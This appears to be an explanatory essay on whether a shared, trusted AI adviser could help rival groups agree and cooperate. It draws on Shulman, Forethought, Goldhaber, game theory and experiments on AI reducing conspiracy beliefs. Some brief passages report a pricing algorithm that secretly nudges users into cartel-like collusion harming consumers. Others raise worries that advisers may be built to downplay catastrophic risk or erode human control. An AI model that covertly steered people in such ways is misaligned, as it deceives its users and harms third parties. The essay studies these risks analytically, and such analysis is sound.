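# The case for a shared, trusted AI authority as an aid to agreement and cooperation

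## What a shared AI adviser is and what it is supposed to do

A shared AI adviser is an AI system, or a set of systems that give the same answers, which people on opposing sides of a dispute all consult and trust. Several writers have proposed that such an adviser could help people agree on facts and, once they agree, cooperate. The disputes they consider range from vaccine policy inside one country to treaties between rival states. The closest existing systems are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They answer questions in ordinary language and are built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text.

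The clearest version of the proposal is in Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (2024), an interview released by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, imagines a very capable and honest system, which he once calls "HonestGPT", whose forecasts anyone can look up. He assumes that many political disputes are about factual questions whose answers are hard or expensive to find. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. People who find the claim convenient talk and act as if it were certain, while their opponents talk and act as if it had no chance. An adviser with no stake would tell both sides that the chance is 70%.

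### The COVID-19 example

Shulman tests the idea on the COVID-19 pandemic, starting before the first case. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and argues that the yearly chance of such an event justified spending tens of billions a year on prevention, perhaps $100 billion. Part of that money would have bought surveillance networks that could identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

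Local officials there may have slowed the flow of bad news upwards, since a panic could have hurt their careers. An AI adviser would have recommended a sensible course given the whole country's aims, and an official who followed it could have pointed to that advice if criticised. The national leadership's own AI systems could have read the newspapers and the muddled local reports, worked out what was happening, and forecast the financial losses and the damage to the ruling party's reputation from an uncontrolled outbreak.

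In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prevented others from testing for the virus while it botched and delayed its own test. Shulman thinks that an adviser the leadership trusted could have shown how the lack of testing would hurt the president's chances of re-election, which would have built pressure to overrule the agency. He thinks such an adviser could also have helped with vaccines. In his view, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production in advance, should have received at least ten times as much money, and European governments that haggled over price lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. The adviser would also have identified likely delays in advance, including commissions that went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days sooner.

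Voters benefit partly from hearing unwelcome facts from a source on their own side. Shulman gives the example of a Republican suspicious of vaccines who learns from Grok that such suspicion was disproportionately killing conservatives. Voters could also ask an AI which party would leave them better off in four years, and how much of the harm from a hurricane was due to a poor response rather than the storm itself.

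In the example, a public forecast changes what officials can be blamed for. Suppose an official privately gives an outbreak a one-in-ten chance of becoming serious. If the official raises the alarm, it will look like a costly mistake nine times in ten. Silence is safer for the official, though terrible for the country, because disaster follows only one time in ten and even then it is hard to show who should have known. With a public forecast, an official who acts can point to it if the outbreak fizzles out, and one who ignores it has no excuse if the outbreak spreads, because everyone knew the best estimate at the time. Shulman applies the same reasoning to politicians who feared embarrassment over paying for a vaccine that might not work. The forecast can influence even officials who don't believe it, as long as voters or superiors will judge them by it.

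Two things weaken the example. Shulman already knows which policies turned out well, whereas a real adviser would have had to find them in January 2020 with little evidence. He also switches between a public adviser, which disciplines politicians, and private ones, which help politicians get what they want. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, raised this second point by asking whether the Democrats, while running against Donald Trump, might have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that much elite and public opinion would find such a plan horrible, and that this kind of sabotage benefits politicians only when the public blames the wrong people. His answer is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the public adviser, since private advice by itself would also make saboteurs more effective.

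### Three jobs

Shulman moves quickly between forecasting elections, exposing politicians' lies and working out deals between countries, but an AI could be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), in which the research organisation Forethought surveys possible near-term tools, treats these jobs separately.

One job of a shared AI adviser is to state facts and make forecasts. A user types in a question, as with a search engine, and gets back a probability as accurate as a top human forecaster's. People can later check the forecasts against what happened, so the adviser can build a track record.

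Forethought's companion piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes a form of mediation in which an AI facilitator interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a statement or a next step, and revises it until it has broad backing. In a more ambitious version for bargaining, each party has an AI delegate that learns its preferences, and a neutral system receives confidential information from all of them and searches for a deal that every side would accept. Impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misstating its position to the mediator. A designer can reduce this incentive but cannot eliminate it without giving up many good deals. A mediator is also hard to judge on accuracy, because everyone may accept a settlement that rests on a shared mistake.

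The remaining job is to check whether parties have kept an agreement, or to rule on a dispute about it. Forethought describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together to do the checking. It goes through one side's confidential records, answers only the questions fixed beforehand, tells both sides how good its access was, and keeps none of the data afterwards. An AI arbitrator would handle disputes by reading the contract, having the parties confirm its interpretation, gathering evidence from each and issuing a reasoned decision. The parties could appeal to people for a larger fee. Forethought rates facilitation as fairly feasible now and confidential monitoring as technically hard. Arbitration is difficult when digital evidence about physical events conflicts, and the full version would have to be provably neutral to a degree that nobody can yet achieve.

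Evidence that an AI does one of these jobs well is therefore only weak evidence that it would do the others well. For example, an AI's success in correcting a false belief about vaccines doesn't show whether the losing party in a dispute would accept its ruling.

### One system or several

"Shared" can mean that everybody consults the same system, or that each camp consults its own and the answers match. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) presents these as two routes to the same end: many political factions could inspect one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and notice that the results tend to converge.

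If the factions share a single system, their trust in it depends on inspection. Their own experts need real access and must rule out hidden flaws, which Shulman regards as very hard when one rival state has built the system and another must rely on it. If each faction has its own system, none has to trust its opponents' engineers. Shulman puts most of his hope in this arrangement, arguing that even inattentive people could see the significance of matching answers from systems built by hostile camps. But the systems may give different answers, and then each side only has a more skilled advocate for its own position. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber adds that this arrangement requires "shared epistemics", a common foundation of method that lets different advisers and people trust one another's reasoning.

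### Trust, authority and agreement

Three pairs of ideas are easy to run together in this subject.

How much people trust something can differ from how trustworthy it is. A charming garage owner can overcharge loyal customers for years while the honest mechanic across the road has no work. The same can happen with AI, and Forethought worries about people trusting information from AI too little as well as too much. How outsiders could check whether an AI is trustworthy depends on their expertise and resources. According to Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), an organisation with its own AI developers could repeat key experiments or even a whole training run, while someone without the technical basics has to rely on track records and on endorsements from people they already trust. Most voters lack those technical basics.

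Epistemic authority gives people a reason to believe something, and practical authority gives them a reason to act even when they disagree. A weather forecaster has epistemic authority, because the forecast is a reason to expect rain but the listener decides whether to take an umbrella. A football referee has practical authority, because a player shown a red card leaves the pitch even if certain that there was no foul. Forethought's model for an AI advisory agency is the Congressional Budget Office, a non-partisan body that informs the US Congress but has no power over how it votes. Formally, HonestGPT also has only epistemic authority. But if Shulman is right about blame, an official who thinks its forecast is mistaken still has a strong motive to follow it, which makes its authority partly practical.

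The last pair is agreement and accuracy. Two friends who read the same out-of-date timetable can agree that their train leaves at 9:10 and meet at the station as planned, only to find that it left at 9:00. A shared adviser that erred would mislead all its users in the same way, so less disagreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

### How widely people use chatbots for information

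The audience for such an adviser is already large. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites company figures of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February. Of these, 49% had used a chatbot, compared with 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*), though Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. Pew's chart *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts the daily share at 24%. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of adults, while 13% got news from chatbots. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results, so many people get AI answers without ever opening a chatbot.

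News habits are changing more slowly. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, based on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which analyses the same survey, reports that only 1% call AI their main source of news. But a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is, which is close to the job Shulman has in mind. Very left-wing and very right-wing people also use chatbots for news more than average, at 16% and 15% respectively.

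These numbers measure reach, but a shared adviser needs more than that. About half of American adults use no chatbot, and the rest use several different brands. Conversations with chatbots are also private, so two neighbours may get the same answer about a vaccine without knowing it. But in Shulman's example, the effect on blame depends on everyone knowing what everyone else has heard.

### The chain the argument needs

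Goldhaber argues that if people trust AI advisers, if the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and if they share those methods, then people could coordinate around their advice. Goldhaber applies this to a runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. The advisers would warn against the process if and only if it was dangerous, and humanity could then hold back together. This kind of argument has five links between a good forecast and a changed course of action.

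1. *The adviser is accurate.* Wiblin suggested to Shulman that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that no adviser could run. Shulman answered that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so there is a skill to improve.
2. *People can tell that it is accurate.* Goldhaber expects "truth-washing", in which many groups advertise their AI as truthful and outsiders struggle to pick out the ones that are.
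3. *Opposing sides trust it.* Shulman concedes that people prefer media that flatter their prejudices, and that some will want an AI that shields their religion or politics from contrary evidence. His best guess is still that most people end up converging on the facts where there are facts to find.
4. *Their beliefs move.* Someone can rely on an adviser for years and reject it on the one question where its answer hurts.
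5. *Their conduct follows.* Politics is also about power, as Wiblin objected, and two governments that agree on every fact may still not trust each other to keep a bargain.

If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. Some uses don't need every link. An official can follow a forecast without believing it, and a mediator can find a compromise without settling any question of fact. The links also don't have to hold for everyone. Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously and switched parties because of it.

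## Why common advice might produce agreement and cooperation

The last two links in that chain are from advice to belief and from belief to conduct. The theory behind them long predates chatbots and comes mostly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The conditions under which people who hear the same advice come to share a belief differ from those under which they cooperate.

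### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who witness an accident and see each other there have common knowledge of it, but two people who read about it separately don't, even if they know every detail.

Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each then sees some private evidence and correctly works out a posterior, the probability afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, however different the evidence.

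To prove this, let P be everything that is common knowledge between the two. P includes the first person's posterior, q₁, so any private evidence this person could have seen that is consistent with P must lead to q₁. The probability of the claim given P alone is an average over those possibilities, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives q₂. But the claim has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

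Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people who have a coin of unknown bias and initially consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. In a paper that Econlib excerpts, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

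If each makes four tosses instead, and one gets three heads while the other gets three tails, the posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. This time neither knows how many tosses the other's number is based on, so they may need several rounds of announcing and revising before they agree. The estimate they agree on can also be wrong, since they will settle on 1/2 even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

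Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely cases, and a claim is true in cases 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still differ because Bob can't rule out case 3, in which Ann wouldn't know his probability.

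Suppose Bob now says "one third" aloud, which publicly rules out case 4. In case 3, Ann would then know that the claim was false. So when she repeats "one half", Bob learns that it must be case 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well. Ann already knew Bob's number, but they agreed only after he announced it. A public forecast can likewise help people agree even if they had all privately guessed what it would be.

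People in political disputes break all of the theorem's assumptions:

- *A common prior.* The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information would always hold the same probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own result might count against this, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which extends the theorem to people and AI systems, drops the assumption, because no AI will start out sharing a prior with every user on every task. It also settles for approximate agreement with high probability.
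- *Honest reasoning.* The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. Shulman's partisans, who treat a 70% chance as certainty or as nothing, do exactly this.
- *Commonly known posteriors.* Telling someone your probability makes it common knowledge only if the two of you trust each other. Opponents in an election campaign assume that the other side is exaggerating.

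People who both trust an adviser's published estimate don't need to trust each other's. But the adviser can't give them a common prior, including one about how reliable the adviser is. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a claim a 50% chance, and the adviser reports that it is true. Ann thinks the adviser is right nine times in ten on such questions, so she moves to 90%. Bob thinks its makers would have made it give that answer regardless of the evidence, so he stays at 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from their priors, but the shared advice has made them disagree.

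### Focal points and the stag hunt

People can sometimes coordinate without agreeing on what is true, as long as they can predict what the others will do. Two visitors who lose each other in Paris may both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. A trusted adviser can create one just by naming an option in public.

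Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and catching hares. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Catching hares is worth 3 whatever the other does. This game is called a stag hunt. It is also called an assurance game because each hunter would like to join the hunt for the stag but needs assurance that the other will too.

If the other hunter joins with probability p, going for the stag is worth 4p on average, against 3 for the hares, so it is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If each hunter puts p at 60%, both hunt hares, though both would prefer the joint hunt. If a trusted adviser then publicly recommends the stag, and each hunter's estimate of p rises to 90%, the stag is worth 3.6 on average. Both now go for it, without any enforcement or change in their aims.

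The same advice given privately might fail. Suppose 80% of hunters consult the adviser, 90% of those follow the advice, and everybody else stays behind. A hunter who has heard the advice should put the chance of a partner joining at 72%, which is too low to justify the risk. Other hunters can make the same calculation and will also stay behind, so far fewer than 90% would follow the advice. Cooperation is harder still in large groups. If eleven parties must all join and each is independently 90% likely to, the chance that any one party's ten partners all join is only 35%. Each would have to be about 97% likely to join before the risk was worth taking.

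In a prisoner's dilemma, even a public announcement doesn't help. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows the average payoffs in both games before and after the announcement.

| Game | Chance that the other cooperates | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from holding back or defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 60% | 2.4 | 3 |
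| Stag hunt | 90% | 3.6 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 |

In the dilemma, defecting yields a higher payoff at every value of p. The announcement increases the advantage of defecting from 1.6 to 1.9, because there is more to gain from exploiting a trusting partner. Rival governments can be in this position even when they agree on every fact.

An adviser can still help if the parties are wrong about the payoffs. Suppose both sides think a lone defector would get 5, and the adviser convinces them that the true figure is 2. If p is the chance that the other side cooperates, cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + p. Cooperating is the better choice when p is above 50%, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt. But if two parties are cooperating because both underestimate what a lone defector would gain, an honest adviser will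 correct them, which may end their cooperation.

### What a mediator can add

In game theory, a mediator can recommend moves as well as provide information. Aumann introduced one version of this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The mediator picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own move. Players may ignore their recommendations, but no player gains by doing so if the others follow theirs.

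*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) calculates how much common advice can help in the game of Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 7. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. If both stand firm, each gets 0. Without help, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each standing firm 40% of the time, for an average payoff of 5.4 each. A public coin toss to decide who yields raises the average to 6. A mediator who chooses "both yield", "only the first yields" or "only the second yields" with equal probability raises it to 6⅓.

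The players have good reason to obey. A player told to stand firm knows the other was told to yield, so obeying brings 9 and disobeying 7. A player told to yield doesn't know what the other was told, so obeying brings 5 on average and disobeying 4.5.

This arrangement depends on secrecy, since a player who knew that both were meant to yield would stand firm and take the 9. A shared adviser that tells everyone everything could run the coin toss but not the better scheme. The arrangement also depends on a common prior. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) relies on that assumption to show that rational players will always end up in a correlated equilibrium, and critics have found the assumption hard to justify. A mediator can largely avoid the problem by announcing the probabilities to everyone beforehand.

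Duffy and Feltovich also tested whether people follow recommendations. Their volunteers typically did when the recommendations formed an equilibrium and paid better than playing without a mediator. They were less willing to follow an equilibrium worth only 4.8 each, or a scheme worth 6.8 in which individual players could gain by cheating. No set of recommendations was followed every time. The volunteers apparently judged the advice by what they would gain from it, which suggests that a shared adviser can't pick just any outcome and expect people to adopt it.

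Advice that raises its users' profits can still harm everyone else. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people, in groups of three, played firms choosing how much to produce. Each firm would make 24.75 units under competition but only 16.5 in a cartel. In one condition, an algorithm secretly lowered its recommendations by the difference. Players in that condition kept output down and earned more than they would have under competition, at the expense of hypothetical consumers. American landlords allegedly raised rents together in a similar way by following one company's pricing software. Players in the experiment also moved faster towards private advice than towards advice shared by the whole group. The shared number was an average, so it fitted each player less well, and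 a focal point is of little use in a game with only one equilibrium.

None of these mediators can rescue a prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting. For that, the mediator has to be able to act. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes an arrangement that he developed with Dov Monderer, known as a mediated equilibrium. Each player may hand over the decision to a mediator whose rule is public. If both hand it over, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that one. With the payoffs used above, a player gets:

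| Own choice | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Use the mediator | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Using the mediator is never worse for a player than defecting, and it is better if the other player also uses it. The mediator can't force anyone to take part, but once a player has handed over the decision, the mediator must be able to carry out the move and the player must be unable to take the decision back. A chatbot that only gives advice doesn't have that power, so a government would have to give an AI control of something real, such as a payment or a shipment.

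Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that relies on promises of money. In the stag hunt, a credible backer could promise 3.5 to any hunter who goes for the stag alone. Hunting the stag then pays 4 with a partner or 3.5 alone, while hunting hares pays 3, so both hunters go for the stag and the backer pays nothing. Promises that end up costing the backer nothing work only for outcomes that are already equilibria, so they can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

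Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators on AI agents in *CoopEval*. They told six language models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without a mechanism, the models got only 7% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. With a mediator the models had proposed and voted for, they got about 70% of the way, and with contracts for payments between players, about 80%. The two weakest models often failed to hand over their decisions to the mediator even when that was in their interest. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium with the mediator in place, so players still need a reason to expect the others to use it. This is another stag hunt, and a public recommendation could help with it.

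### Whether rival systems would give the same answers

Many parties would never trust a single mediator or adviser. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to predict events accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine the inside of a neural network, to find out what their model represents as true. He expects the answers to match, just as scientists from all the world's religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived, even though those religions have incompatible creation stories. This agreement would give the parties a focal point.

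The comparison with science is good as far as motives go. A Hindu geologist and a Baptist one have no common religious reason to favour the same date, so religious bias can't explain their agreement. Similarly, matching answers from rival models would be good evidence that neither party had planted them. But geologists can also check their conclusions against new rocks, while two models trained on much the same text may repeat its mistakes.

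*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models readily agree even when a question has no correct answer. The researchers asked people and 16 models to do things like name any city or any letter of the alphabet. When they rewarded matching answers, two people matched 31% of the time and two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time. When they rewarded different answers, people still matched 4% of the time and copies 27%. Copies also matched more often than people when neither was rewarded. Pairs of different models agreed less than copies but more than people, probably because their training data overlaps and their designs are similar.

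Models could agree on factual questions because their answers are correct, not only because the models are alike. But their similarity makes agreement between rival systems weaker evidence than agreement between rival geologists, unless the systems learned from different material. Shulman's plan requires separate training for accuracy, which would help if the data were separate too.

It also requires outcomes to train on. Shulman admits that these are scarce for large questions, because there has been only one history. A developer can test a model on what happened to a million workers, whose lives are partly independent, but not on a million world economies. And training a model on the fact that 2008 brought a recession also gives it some information about that year's unemployment, so predicting that unemployment is no longer a fair test. One of his remedies is to find rules of reasoning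 that work where answers are known and apply them where they aren't. He would check the rules by asking, for example, whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics.

A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a later post by Goldhaber, doubts that skill carries over so easily, because AI systems need far more data than people do and so fall behind in philosophy and long-term strategy, where feedback is scarce. Feedback is also scarce in many political disputes. Rival systems could build up a convincing record of predicting next month's inflation and still have no record of predicting whether a treaty will keep the peace for thirty years.

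### Goldhaber's argument

Goldhaber relies on all of these ideas in arguing that AI advisers could help humanity avoid an intelligence explosion, the runaway process of AI designing better AI. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People consult AI advisers and trust them.
2. The advisers deserve that trust, because they use reliable methods and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisers share enough of their methods for people and other advisers to trust their reasoning.
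4. Such advisers will warn against an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it is a real danger.
5. Everyone knows that nearly everyone else has a similar adviser, so each person expects the others to reach the same conclusion.
6. People and governments with these expectations will hold back together.

Goldhaber states the first three as premises, and the others come from the conclusion and two scenarios. In one scenario, members of the public realise that people of every background have heard the same warning. This sets off a preference cascade, in which people who had kept a view to themselves learn how many others hold it and begin to act on it. In the other, every government has good strategic advice, so leaders understand what their moves would lead to and know that their rivals understand this too. Goldhaber suggests in a footnote that sound methods might lead to shared methods, by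 Aumann's theorem, but keeps the third premise separate because real advisers and users won't be perfectly rational.

Goldhaber lists six doubts. Advisers may give users persuasive support for whatever they already believe. Checking whether the advice is wise may be too hard. AI companies have a motive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks. The fourth doubt is truth-washing, described earlier. Trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than clever ones, and people who rely on advisers may gradually lose control over decisions.

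None of these serious doubts concerns step 6, where the payoffs matter most. If an intelligence explosion would ruin everyone, including whoever started it, then the choice to hold back is a stag hunt, and a shared warning could be enough to make everyone hold back. If the winner could expect a decisive advantage over its rivals, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets the payoff of 5, and the warning makes no difference. Goldhaber writes that excellent strategic advice turns an adversarial game into a cooperative one, but it can do that here only if the racers had misjudged what winning would bring.

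Step 5 is also fragile, because it relies on an inference instead of a public announcement. I infer that your adviser warned you because mine warned me and the two are similar. The hunters who got their advice in private could make the same inference, but a modest share of people who didn't listen was enough to keep everyone at home.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* comes closer to addressing this problem. It argues that if different groups listen to different models, some will be cautious while others race ahead, which "would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma". That description is right for a group advised that racing is to its advantage. The cautious groups may still be in a stag hunt in which they can no longer expect enough partners. The post proposes building institutions around the models, such as structured debate and tests of how well a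 model reasons.

### Disputes about values

Aumann's theorem concerns probabilities, and people who agree on every probability can still want different things. Suppose two parents accept a forecast that an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming serious. One thinks a serious outbreak would be 20 times as bad as closing the schools, so closing them would prevent twice as much expected harm as it causes. The other thinks it would be only five times as bad, so closing them would cause twice as much harm as it prevents. A better forecast could bring them to the same choice only by moving the chance below 5%, where both would keep the schools open, or above 20%, where both would close them.

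Shulman replies, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that arguments about values usually come with factual claims, and that many of those claims are false. For example, opponents of women's rights used to argue that women should be kept out of certain professions because they didn't want to enter them, but if that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. He expects that careful checking would expose embarrassing errors in every ideology. That would narrow many disputes, but it would not help the two parents, who have no factual claim left to check.

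More accurate information can start a dispute. Two villages may support a new bypass while neither knows which of them it will run past. Once a trusted adviser forecasts the route, the village beside it has a reason to object.

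## Experiments in which an AI changes factual beliefs

The case for a shared AI adviser depends on people changing their minds when an AI tells them something unwelcome. Researchers can test this by measuring a belief, letting the person talk to an AI that disagrees, and measuring the belief again. Much of this work uses conspiracy theories, because psychologists had often assumed that no brief conversation could weaken people's belief in them. If an AI can weaken someone's belief that NASA faked the moon landings, it has a fair chance of correcting milder partisan errors.

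### The first conspiracy experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI condensed each description into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of messages that answered the participant's evidence. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. Afterwards, everyone rated their statement again.

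Belief in the conspiracy theories discussed fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs and spread to conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

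The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected release of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers in the main analysis instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own.

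### Facts, trust or conversation

These people could have been persuaded by the facts the AI gave them, by its standing as a machine they had been told was neutral, or by its patience and politeness. The result supports the idea of an AI authority if its standing persuaded them, but if the facts did, the AI was more like a well-informed friend.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 American participants, whose belief initially averaged about 82 out of 100.

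| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They left the participant's own evidence out of the statement to be rated | 13.3 |
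| They took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and arguments made a clear difference. The two changes to the rating procedure show that the original result did not come from how the researchers measured belief. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of at least 6 or 7 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

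The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its conversations, it began by asking the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the AI needed a conversation to change beliefs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. It fell by 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

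These results give a rough upper limit on how much people defer to an AI. When the AI called their theory false and added stories and appeals but no facts, belief fell by less than 4 points, and about a point of that would probably have happened anyway, judging by the control group. If people accepted whatever an AI told them, its verdict alone should have been enough to change their minds. The limit is rough because the instruction that removed facts also removed sources and precise detail, and because an AI that gives no reasons may seem evasive. People might defer more to a system with a long public record of being right.

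The participants' own explanations support this. Those who became less confident in their belief mainly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. Those who didn't change their minds complained about thin evidence, but some also thought the AI was biased.

The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI more. The researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, a total of 2,594 people, who had all rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale beforehand. Each step up the scale added 2.13 points to the effect. Among people with low trust, one standard deviation below the average, the effect was still 10.7 points.

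The researchers call the role of trust modest, which is fair for a single step on the trust scale. But the scale has six steps from bottom to top, so if the relationship is linear, the most trusting people would move almost 13 points more than the least trusting, about as much as the whole effect in the second experiment. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups, since the researchers did not assign trust at random.

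### What this means for an authority

The AI's word alone did little to change beliefs in these experiments, so the AI was mostly not acting as an epistemic authority. Showing people evidence reduces how much trust they need, as when a doctor shows a patient the X-ray instead of only prescribing pills. The experiments therefore weaken the case for an AI authority but support the case for an AI adviser, which could persuade people who would never accept a claim just because an AI made it.

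Even when an AI gives reasons, though, people still have to trust it. In discussing 9/11, the AI claimed that, according to the American standards institute NIST, the steel in the towers reached up to 1,000°C. Few participants could check this while chatting, so most had to trust that NIST had reported the figure and that the AI hadn't left out something that changed its meaning.

The adviser can also show little of its evidence in some of its jobs. An AI auditor that has read a rival's confidential records can't reveal them to support its conclusions. A forecaster may estimate a 70% probability by weighing hundreds of small considerations, none of which would persuade anyone alone. In both cases, people have to judge the claim mainly by its source.

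In the standard dialogue of the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true. Among those who began above the midpoint, 16.5% ended below it, and 23% did so in the second experiment. If a sceptic rated the same theory at 10, the conversation would narrow the gap between the sceptic and the average believer from about 70 points to about 60.

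Beliefs that a person's friends and family also hold are more like the partisan beliefs a shared adviser would have to correct. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely believed the theory, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did. The dialogue's effect relative to the control was 9.8 points for theories that people called very or extremely important to their worldview and 14.7 points for less important ones, but the gap between these two effects could be due to chance.

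### When people think the AI is human

If people were deferring to a machine because it seemed neutral, the effect should shrink when they think they are talking to a person. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 participants. They discussed either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. Belief fell by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the result held even assuming that everyone who left early kept their belief unchanged.

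So the label "AI" added little. But experts also have credibility, so the comparison can't show how people would respond to the same facts from someone they thought ignorant or hostile. The source can reduce the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI persuades less when people think it is politically biased.

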